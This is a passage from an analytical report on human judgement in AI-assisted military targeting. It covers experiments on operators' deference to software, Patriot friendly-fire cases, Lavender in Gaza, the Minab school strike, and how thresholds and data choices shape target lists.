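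Participants showed some signs of judgement. They kept their first answer more often when it was right and when they believed they had seen civilians. Holbrook and colleagues state that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

### Soldiers who distrust the machine

Few of those participants had any reason to be good at spotting enemies. In 2025, Horowitz, Kahn and Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?*, compares the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Counting only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the researchers estimate that the figures were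 8 percent and 18 percent.

The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still being tested, and whether the adviser was human made little difference. This is roughly how people should treat advice, and it suggests that operators will use information about a system's reliability if they get it.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that distrust was much more common than over-reliance. The 45 percent figure is probably far too high. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, there should have been about 519 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, although the researchers say it covers only those in which the AI disagreed. If so,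 cadets who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

An Australian experiment provides better evidence that soldiers can ignore a machine. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 officer cadets in the role of a gunner covering a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with, for example, a rifle or a camera, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were false. The labels did not detectably improve or worsen the cadets' decisions. An experiment with only 81 people could have missed a small effect, but the researchers' explanation that the cadets could see the stranger and trusted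 what they saw is plausible.

This fits well with the drone experiments. The gunners ignored the machine when they had evidence of their own, whereas Holbrook's participants, who had almost none, followed it. The operator with the 87 is more like Holbrook's participants.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closest to her situation. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Yahli Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is one of the two lawyers who defended the soldier's freedom not to shoot. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), he reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information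 came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The team found no evidence of automation bias. He complains that legal scholars have so often repeated without evidence the claim that people rubber-stamp recommendations that it risks becoming conventional wisdom, but he also warns against relying on a single study.

He has a point, and this result challenges the view that operators inevitably defer to software. But an operator can be warier of software than of a colleague and still fail to examine the case in front of her. If she approves fewer of the software's nominations regardless of their merits, she will spare some civilians and some fighters without having judged any of them.

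Distrust of the system can also kill people. When the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress, according to *What is Human in Judgment?*. The crew did more than press a button. But independence from the machine has little value if the operator's judgement is worse than the machine's, so she needs to know when the system is likely to be right as well as when it is likely to be wrong.

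Experiments like these can show what makes people defer and compare one screen with another, but they cannot measure how often trained operators defer at work. Training may make operators more careful than the public, but long experience with a good system may make them less careful. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in the West Point study, found that people over-rely more on automation that is always highly accurate than on automation whose accuracy varies. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short for anyone to grow complacent. It also could not test whether people miss things that the system fails to flag, such as a family in the house next door, and no participant had to justify refusing the robot's advice in a memo to a colonel.

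### Do the remedies work?

One remedy is to have the operator record her own judgement before she sees the machine's. She can then compare the two, and a disagreement gives her a reason to look again. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they get the advice, or giving it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance, but the task was planning healthy meals, so the result may not apply to targeting.

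Everyone in the drone experiments gave an answer before hearing from the robot, and most still gave way when it disagreed. They might have given way even more often without that step, but no comparison group saw the advice first, so we cannot tell. Recording a judgement first seems unlikely to help much if the person has little to base it on.

It is also awkward to apply when the software has picked the man, because the operator has no opinion of him until his score brings up his name. An army could get around this by showing her files without scores, including some for people below the threshold, and asking which describe fighters. This would take longer, but the army would learn how often its operators agree with the software when they don't know what it recommends, which seems worth knowing before anyone relies on their approval.

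Forced delays have the same weakness. If the approve button stays grey for ten minutes, a busy operator with nothing more to read will just wait for it to light up. A delay helps if she can use it to call the drone crew.

In the Israeli experiments, soldiers approved fewer strikes when software recommended them than when human officers did, and more detailed information closed that gap. According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. But the soldiers may just have become easier to persuade, which is an improvement only if explanations persuade people of good recommendations more than of bad ones. A review by Romeo and Conti, also cited in the West Point study, found that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that made users engage critically with the output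 and verify it independently worked best. "High communication risk" gives an operator nothing to verify, but if she is told "eleven calls to this number in March", she can ask somebody whose number it is and who had the phone then.

Even small changes in a recommendation's wording may affect how much operators trust it. In a target-identification experiment, *Teammates Instead of Tools*, participants distrusted a software agent most when it reported what it "thinks" a target is, and less when it reported that it had "marked" the target and asked for consent. The researchers suspect that "thinks" makes people ask why. An army that wants its operators to ask why should perhaps choose "thinks", even though designers who want users to trust their product would choose "marked".

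Showing several options is meant to restore the alternatives that a single recommendation hides, but none of these experiments tested whether it does. A list of five names ranked by the same software would not help much, since any fault in the scoring affects all five. It would be more useful to show several things the army could do about one man, including watching him for another week and leaving him alone.

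Armies favour training as the remedy. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026) that any training with AI should include training against over-reliance. The West Point results give this some support, since the cadets receive instruction in AI and were less easily misled than the civilians. But the researchers admit that they cannot prove the training was responsible. The cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians and were better at recognising aircraft, with 77 percent correct in practice against 52 percent. The difference in following bad advice did remain after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve is right, though, a short introduction to AI could make over-reliance worse by moving people from ignorance to the middling level of knowledge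 at which they follow AI most.

Van Diggelen and colleagues would design the whole team of people and machines around human control, because they think single fixes don't address the problem. In their proposal, humans make every moral decision and get the time and information to make it, while machines may carry out moral decisions that people have already made. The division of labour can shift as circumstances change. People exercise prior control before a moral problem arises and real-time control as it arises. Prior control gives them more time to think but less information about the situation. The group therefore wants to settle as many moral questions as possible in advance and keep real-time control for last-minute corrections. It tried some of its methods with military users in a case study of soldiers and robots on a search and rescue task.

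The proposal is sensible about time, but it sets an impossible standard for targeting software. It defines a moral decision as any decision that affects human values, and it rules out any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of such a decision. Taken literally, this forbids the score of 87, because a score is meant to influence the outcome. The proposal acknowledges that the line between carrying out a moral decision and making one cannot be clearly defined, and leaves it to expert judgement.

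### Losing the skill

All these remedies assume that the operator has her own judgement to protect. The philosopher Shannon Vallor warns of moral deskilling, the loss of the ability to make moral decisions through lack of practice. Dobos and colleagues compare it to a muscle wasting away. They also describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine because doing so spares them guilt if things go wrong. An operator who does this defers to make the job bearable, not out of laziness or lack of information, so an on-screen explanation will not remove her reason for deferring.

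Ringquist and Thompson worry that a system could make every decision more accurate while making the officers who use it worse at deciding. They draw on Aristotle, for whom people acquire practical wisdom by repeatedly deliberating about particular cases. Deferring is also a habit, and it shapes character as much as deliberating does. They do not recommend ignoring the software, since an officer who routinely refuses help that would improve decisions lacks prudence.

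*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* offers some experimental evidence for a related effect. People who had worked on a classification task with a biased AI kept making its mistakes when they later worked without it, and extended the bias to ambiguous cases. The experiments tested classification rather than moral judgement, but they suggest a problem with asking operators to record their own judgement before seeing the system's recommendation. After a year with a scoring system, an operator who writes down her independent view of a man may be applying the system's criteria from memory.

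Operators can also learn from practice with a system. Van Diggelen and colleagues expect users to get better at predicting how it will respond, and an operator who has seen it fail a hundred times knows things that aren't in any manual. But she needs someone to tell her when it failed. Holbrook's participants never found out, and an operator may not find out either after her targets have been killed.

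### Speed or judgement

Armies buy these systems largely because they are fast. Shereshevsky imagines a traditional process that finds a hundred legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that finds fifty in a day. Spending even half an hour on each of those fifty would take 25 hours. An operator who repeats the system's analysis slows the army to roughly its previous pace. Otherwise she has to rely on the system, and her approval is only as sound as her reasons for relying on it. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that targeting may already be moving faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

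Better software may make this harder. Another article in War on the Rocks argues that the more creative an AI's proposals become, the less commanders will be able to understand them. It cites General Sherman, who thought Grant's plan for taking Vicksburg in the American Civil War was unsound but followed orders and saw it succeed. The most valuable proposals, those that commanders could not have come up with themselves, would then also be the hardest to check. But Sherman could at least argue with Grant, and we remember the story because the plan worked.

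The dilemma is less severe when a target is much quicker to check than to find, such as a tank that software found by searching a thousand hours of video. The man scored at 87 can't be checked that quickly, because the evidence that could contradict his score may not exist until somebody collects it, which could mean watching his house for days. An army that wants real approvals for people like him can still let software suggest where to look, but it can't attack faster than its people can check the targets.

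## What did operators decide in wars fought with these systems?

Wars test operators better than any experiment does, but the records are much worse. Investigators have published a good deal about air-defence crews who shot down the wrong aircraft. Outsiders know about operators in Gaza and Iran mostly from anonymous officers and officials, whose accounts the armies concerned have disputed or declined to comment on.

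### Air defence and the Patriot shootings

Air-defence systems detect, track and classify objects in the sky, and can shoot them down. At least 89 militaries use them, and they have automated parts of the operator's job for decades. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 such systems and looked closely at four that had brought down airliners or friendly military aircraft.

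One was the system on the Vincennes. The others were the missile system that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, the one that shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in 2020, and the American Patriot. In the Tehran case, Iran's own investigators said the crew had moved their unit and failed to realign its radar, which was off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner that had just taken off therefore seemed to be coming from a different direction. The operator could not reach his superiors, fired anyway, and killed 176 people.

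Bode and Watts argue that as armies handed over more tasks, operators went from controlling the machines to supervising them, and ended up with roles that are "minimal but impossibly complex". An operator may have almost nothing to do for hours and then have a few seconds to work out whether the machine is wrong.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within ten days. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March, and both of its crew died. According to British Ministry of Defence findings published the following year, the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. To the battery's crew, it looked as if a missile was diving at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had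 failed. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also had limited information about what else was in the air. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

The crew had followed their procedures. But the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many models that exist around the world, though they could have been limited to those Iraq might have used. The inquiry also found that the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms.

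On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The system reported a ballistic missile where there was none. An officer ordered the launchers from "standby" to "ready", apparently expecting to decide later whether to fire. But the system was in auto-fire mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. If Scharre is right, the officer gave the order that led to the pilot's death without deciding to shoot at anything.

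The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles in a war in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles, even rare misclassifications were likely to kill somebody eventually. The board also noted that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software.

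### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israeli officers reviewing targets in Gaza did not have a missile diving at them, so the case for a hurried decision was much weaker.

In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that in the first weeks of the war Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system was right about 90 percent of the time. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name.

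One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. He said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The main check was whether the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a female target had to be a mistake.

One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of those people were not militants even by the army's own definition, although the army did not attack everyone on the list. The sources said that Lavender had wrongly flagged police and civil-defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Checking that the target was male would catch almost none of these mistakes.

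They also described a tracking system called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, where the army often bombed him. Two of the sources said that, early in the war, the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The report supports the sources' account of the limits commanders set, but not their account of how long officers spent on each name.

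The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Both this account of the rules and the officers' account of what they did could be true if officers under pressure ignored the rules, or if superiors told them that 20 seconds was long enough to examine a target.

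The Gospel, a related system, nominates buildings as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that it had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war, whereas the air force used to get about 50 a year in Gaza. Reporters have published less about how long analysts spend on its nominations. The military has said that the goal is for the Gospel's recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely. That is a reasonable goal for the engineers, but, as in the German air force's test, agreement doesn't show that people are still using their own judgement.

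Later work has not settled the dispute. Ringquist and Thompson write that in Gaza, machines took seconds to make decisions that once took people minutes or hours. The West Point study questions reports of such short reviews. In August 2025, +972 and the Guardian reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May. By then, Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The military disputed the figures, and the database would miss fighters whom nobody had identified. It covers the whole campaign, so it can't show how accurate Lavender was or how carefully anyone reviewed its output.

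The military has not published how many of the names produced by Lavender its analysts rejected. That number would greatly help in judging whether they examined each name independently. If they did, and Lavender was wrong about one name in ten, they should have rejected thousands.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites US officials who said the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. The version in use ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

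A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each decision could have taken longer, since many people can review targets at once and can start weeks before a war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators had for review was "exceedingly small", but no public account gives the review time for any particular strike.

On the first morning, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while parents were arriving to take their children home. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 dead. Airwars identified 123 of them as children, all 13 or younger, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The school shared a walled compound with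 a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Its building had belonged to the base until the Iranians fenced it off and turned it into a school more than a decade earlier.

The school was itself a target, not collateral damage from an attack on the base. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out that early findings suggest the missiles hit the building they were aimed at. People had put the school on the target list and left it there.

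Most accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. Central Command produced the coordinates from old information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to sources quoted in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who developed the targets never learned of it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a missed note and computer systems that did not exchange information. Even an operator who read the building's file carefully may therefore have seen only a military site.

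A second explanation puts more of the blame on commanders. CNN's sources said that senior officers bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. They did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says the alerts were built into the software used to develop targets. If these sources are right, the software displayed warnings that its data might be wrong, as a good decision-support system should.

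In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review also blamed staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) repeated this in a partisan newsletter under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which goes well beyond Bloomberg's report because the officials listed AI as one of several contributing factors. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

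Former military officials had already taken the opposite view in March. They told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people were responsible and had curated the stale data that went into Maven, as Air Force Times reported. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* adds that AI tends to get the blame even when there is no evidence that anyone used it. Nobody has shown publicly that Maven nominated the school or raised its priority as a target.

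These explanations are compatible, and the first can produce such a strike on its own. In 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, though no AI was used to choose the target. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the agency had picked the wrong building and that its databases did not show the embassy's new address.

AI could still have made the mistake in Minab more likely by letting commanders strike a thousand targets on the first day, including many whose files nobody had recently checked. But the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. Even if rechecking took an hour per target, fifty analysts could have covered a thousand targets in 20 hours. Some targets would have needed new satellite images and much more time, but commanders could have struck those later.

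Cuts to the staff who protect civilians probably increased the risk to civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had shrunk the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which stopped its work updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not strike. Wes Bryant, who used to work at the center, told the Associated Press that people at the Pentagon knew the lists were out of date.

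### The unpublished inquiry

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had not released its findings as of late November. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

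The military normally reviews a strike in three stages. Cohen reported in July that it had finished the first two within a week, and that they indicated an American strike had hit the school. In the third stage, analysts study all the relevant images and other intelligence, but nobody had ordered it by early July. One source said the Pentagon was "in damage control". A US official said instead that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage. A general from outside Central Command ran that investigation and submitted a report in April. Central Command then held on to the report because, the official said, the failures went back years and needed further examination.

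President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States had done it. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been to blame, but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report.

Members of Congress have been asking about the strike since March. In a letter quoted in TechFinitive's *Is the military's use of AI to blame for civilian casualties*, House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" They have not received a public answer. In July, 25 Democratic senators asked for the results and for a plan to prevent another such strike, according to Common Dreams. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator who sits on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, said that Congress had not been told enough. At the September hearing in Washington, witnesses said that human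 approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, Oliverio reported.

### Did the failure lie at approval or earlier?

In the Tornado case, humans exercised most of their control over the targeting decision before the moment of use. Bode and Watts would probably disagree with this conclusion, because they consider control at the moment of use more decisive than control during research and development. They want operators to understand how a system classifies targets and where it goes wrong, to know the situation around them, and to be able to question the machine's decisions. The Patriot crew fell short on all three. A crew that knew how readily the system misclassified aircraft as missiles might not have fired.

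Still, a crew that believes a missile is about to hit it cannot question much in a minute. Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles would probably have saved the two airmen without requiring anything more of the crew. Bode and Watts could reply that the crew's judgment is needed too, because no set of criteria covers every case and the crew is the last chance to catch what the criteria miss. But that doesn't make the failure the crew's. In Scharre's account of the Hornet case, no one approved the firing, which resulted from a setting whose effect the officer seems to have misunderstood.

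It is harder to say what operators decided in Gaza, because the accounts conflict. If Abraham's sources are right, officers approved targets with almost no review, as their superiors had arranged. Those superiors knew of an error rate of about 10 percent, considered it acceptable, and allowed officers to check only the target's sex. They had in effect decided about the whole list before any officer looked at a name on it. If the military is right, analysts judged each case, and the wrongful deaths resulted at least partly from their mistakes. Determining which account is right would require approval logs, rejection rates and the files themselves, none of which are public. The finding that Israeli soldiers were warier of software than of human intelligence officers gives some reason to doubt that officers approved everything, but the soldiers in that experiment did not have to get through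 dozens of real names in a day.

In Minab, the record points to two earlier failures. Agencies kept a false description of the building for years after one of their own analysts had corrected it. Then, according to CNN, commanders who knew that much of the data was stale went ahead anyway. This second decision doesn't fit neatly into the data-input stage or the approval stage, because the commanders were judging whether a large body of old intelligence was good enough to attack on, and they may never have thought about this building. Whoever approved the school as a target probably relied on their judgement, much as Ekelhof's pilot relies on the planners. Nobody outside the military knows who that was, what the file contained, whether the warning was visible at that point, or how long the review took.

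People had seven years to question the entry on the school in Minab, so speed explains less than the critics suggest. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, worries that AI produces verdicts faster than anyone can question them, and wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements should stay with people. But requiring human approval on the day would have added one more person looking at the same false description.

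Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies what militaries already do. There is little sign so far that Maven has made American strikes safer, and Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that its early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. According to Cohen, Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to what the service members involved in the Minab case had told investigators, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

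## What does a person decide when choosing the data and the criteria?

The crew that shot down the Tornado relied on criteria for identifying missiles that other people had written. If Abraham's sources are right, the officers in Gaza worked through a list whose error rate their superiors had already accepted. Many of the choices people make at the data-input stage determine who can end up on the list, even though they look like routine technical work. An engineer adds a data source or moves a slider with nobody's name on the screen.

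| Choice | What it settles | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Category of target | Whether the system looks for radars, vehicles or people | Political leaders and senior commanders, with legal advice |
| Data sources | Whose records the system has, and whose are missing | Intelligence agencies |
| Labels on training examples | What the system learns to treat as a fighter | Analysts and developers |
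| Features | Which facts about a person can raise the score | Developers, sometimes through a learning algorithm |
| Threshold | How many names go on the list, and how many of them are wrong | Commanders or developers |
| Area and time limit | Whom the system can reach, and how old the human judgement is by then | Commanders |
| Exclusions | Which places stay off the list | Regional commands, using agencies' data |
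| Accepted civilian deaths | Which attacks need a superior's permission | Political leaders and senior commanders |

The operator does not appear in the right-hand column. Someone who launches a weapon herself may choose the area and the type of target, but the operator looking at the score of 87 made none of the eight choices behind it and may not know who did.

NATO's targeting cycle also involves technical choices of this kind. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes standards set in advance for how accurately sensors must locate an object and for the object's size and movement.

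Some of these choices also determine how much people will decide later. The SPICE-250 is an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets by their appearance, and the pilot normally assigns one target to each bomb. The manufacturer says the user's rules of engagement determine whether a bomb that can't find its target may attack another one. If a future version can pick a second target automatically, a line in those rules could transfer that choice from the pilot to the bomb.

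People also decide how recent the data must be. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) made regional commanders responsible for the list of places that American forces must not strike and for tables of how many people live where. It required images used to estimate civilian harm to be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if nothing suggested that the area had changed. The Joint Chiefs have since replaced that version. A rule like this limits the age of the images but not the age of the label in the database, which was wrong in Minab.

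### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

Armies rarely publish error rates for systems that pick out people. The most detailed public example is old and comes from an intelligence agency, the US National Security Agency (NSA). In June 2012, NSA analysts presented a method for finding al-Qaeda's couriers in Pakistan from phone records. Their slides, published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), do not mention strikes, but they show the analysts making most of the choices in the table.

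The analysts started with the phones of seven known couriers. They described each phone by 80 features, such as how many different cell towers it had connected to, and looked for similar phones among about 55 million. They included only phones seen in Pakistan that had never left Pakistan or Afghanistan. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* points out that Pakistan had more than 180 million people at the time. Most of the population therefore had no record of its own, and the search could not find a courier who carried no phone.

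The analysts taught the program what an ordinary person looked like by drawing 100,000 phones at random and assuming that none belonged to a courier, which was probably true of nearly all of them. Their way of finding more couriers is harder to defend. They searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers that showed "interesting" travel patterns, so the program learned what suspicious travel was from examples the analysts had selected using their own idea of it.

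The choice of features and algorithm greatly affected how many ordinary phones were flagged. The analysts compared versions that were each allowed to miss half the couriers. A simple comparison with the average courier flagged 20 percent of ordinary phones when it used all 80 features, and 43 percent when it used only those for outgoing activity. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, flagged 0.18 percent. Adding the extra examples from the reports lowered this to 0.008 percent, according to the results table in *SKYNET*.

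Popular Science calculates that a false alarm rate of 0.18 percent in 55 million records comes to about 99,000 phones. Even a rate of 0.008 percent comes to 4,400, probably far more than the number of couriers al-Qaeda had. The rates are also unreliable, because the analysts tested the program by hiding one of the seven couriers at a time and seeing whether it could find him. Patrick Ball, a statistician who studies human rights abuses, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic", according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. That headline claims much more than the slides show. A specialist quoted in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* thought the algorithm was good but the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative.

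When the analysts ran the program on all the phones, the NSA was already monitoring 21 of the 500 with the highest scores, and the analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track. Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to a man who worked for Al Jazeera. A reporter who covers armed groups may well travel and make calls much as their couriers do. The slide also gave the man's number in an American database of terrorism suspects, so the analysts may not have regarded his high score as a mistake.

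### What one change of setting does

In a hypothetical town with 100,000 adults, 2,000 are fighters and 98,000 are civilians. A system scores all of them, and somebody has to choose between a stricter threshold, A, and a looser one, B.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters on the list | 1,600 (80% of all fighters) | 1,800 (90%) |
| Civilians on the list | 980 (1% of all civilians) | 2,940 (3%) |
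| Total names | 2,580 | 4,740 |
| Share of names that are correct | 62% | 38% |
| Review at 20 seconds per name | 14 hours | 26 hours |
| Review at 20 minutes per name | 860 hours | 1,580 hours |

Under setting A, the system clears 99 percent of civilians, yet more than a third of the names on its list belong to civilians. The town has 49 civilians for every fighter, so the 1 percent who are not cleared equal about half the number of fighters in the town.

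Moving from A to B adds 200 fighters and 1,960 civilians, though nobody has considered any of them individually. Only about 9 percent of the people added are fighters, but readers can't see this from the average for the whole list. The same problem affects the man scored at 87, who would be near the bottom of the list if the threshold were 85. The share of fighters there is probably well below the average.

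Whoever picks B has in effect judged that reaching 200 more fighters is worth putting 1,960 more civilians on the list, almost ten for each fighter. They may not know they have made this judgement if the software shows them only a slider marked "sensitivity". The developers could easily display both numbers, provided they had reliable error rates to calculate them from.

B can be the right choice. Setting A misses 400 fighters, some of whom may go on to kill people, and B misses half as many. A list on which 38 percent of the names are correct is very good if analysts use it only to decide whom to investigate, but appalling if the army uses it to decide whom to bomb. Choosing the threshold sensibly therefore requires knowing what the army will do with the names, and a developer who sets it before delivery may not know that.

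The choice of area also affects the share of names on the list that are correct. Suppose the army uses the same system, at setting A, in a second town, where only 500 of the 100,000 adults are fighters. The system lists 400 fighters and 995 civilians, so only 29 percent of the names are correct, although the threshold has not changed. A commander who extends a search from a stronghold to the quiet districts around it lowers the share of correct names in the same way.

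Lowering the threshold also reduces the time analysts have to review each name, unless the army hires more of them. Under setting A, one person can review the 2,580 names in about 14 hours at 20 seconds each. At 20 minutes each, the review takes 860 hours, or nearly eleven days for ten analysts working eight hours a day. If the army switches to the lower threshold of setting B and gives the same ten analysts the same eleven days, they have about 11 minutes per name and a larger share of mistakes to catch.

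### Turning legal standards into numbers

The laws of war set few numerical thresholds. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian if they doubt whether the person is one, but it does not specify how much doubt is enough. Commanders have relied on what a reasonable commander would think. Software can't apply that standard unless somebody converts it into something the software can calculate.

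Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, suggests that an army could decide, for example, that doubt ends when the system calculates an 80 percent probability that the person is not a civilian. Vestner thinks the figure could vary with the situation but must be at least 50 percent, because below that the uncertainty outweighs the certainty.

By that measure, the list under setting B fails even the minimum. The list under setting A passes on average, but many of the people just above its threshold would probably fail if assessed individually. Fifty percent is also a very low standard. If an army attacked a hundred people who were each 51 percent likely to be combatants, it would expect about 49 of them to be civilians, so it would be odd for it to claim it had no doubt about any of them.

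Other standards are harder to convert. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, which depends partly on whether they act in support of one side against the other. Software cannot observe intentions directly, so Vestner expects armies to infer them from behaviour such as movements and social contacts. The law also requires armies to take all feasible precautions. An army might classify a precaution as unfeasible if it had less than a 20 percent chance of preventing civilian harm and would put the army at a serious military disadvantage. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Researchers have already built a model that assigns numerical weights to the harm and the advantage.

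Vestner sees this as an advantage because armies would have to state explicitly what they now leave to a commander's good sense, and allies could compare what each had specified. Maya Brehm of Article 36 doubts that algorithms can capture these legal categories at all. In her view, detecting a firearm would not make the person holding it a lawful target, even with further data on clothing, gestures and location. She adds that the reasons that count under the law are those of the commanders who decide on an attack, not those of sensor technicians or program designers.

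Vestner's own examples partly support Brehm. When behaviour is used as a proxy for intention, the number may be precise but measure something other than what the legal test requires. But Vestner is right that stating a number can expose a judgement that vague language would have hidden, and a commander who had to write "51 percent" in an order might reconsider it.

The American military long used one such number, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, or NCV. If a strike was expected to kill more civilians than the NCV, an officer had to ask a superior before carrying it out. According to BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, the military worked out the number in secret, the president and the defence secretary approved it, and it then went into the rules of engagement.

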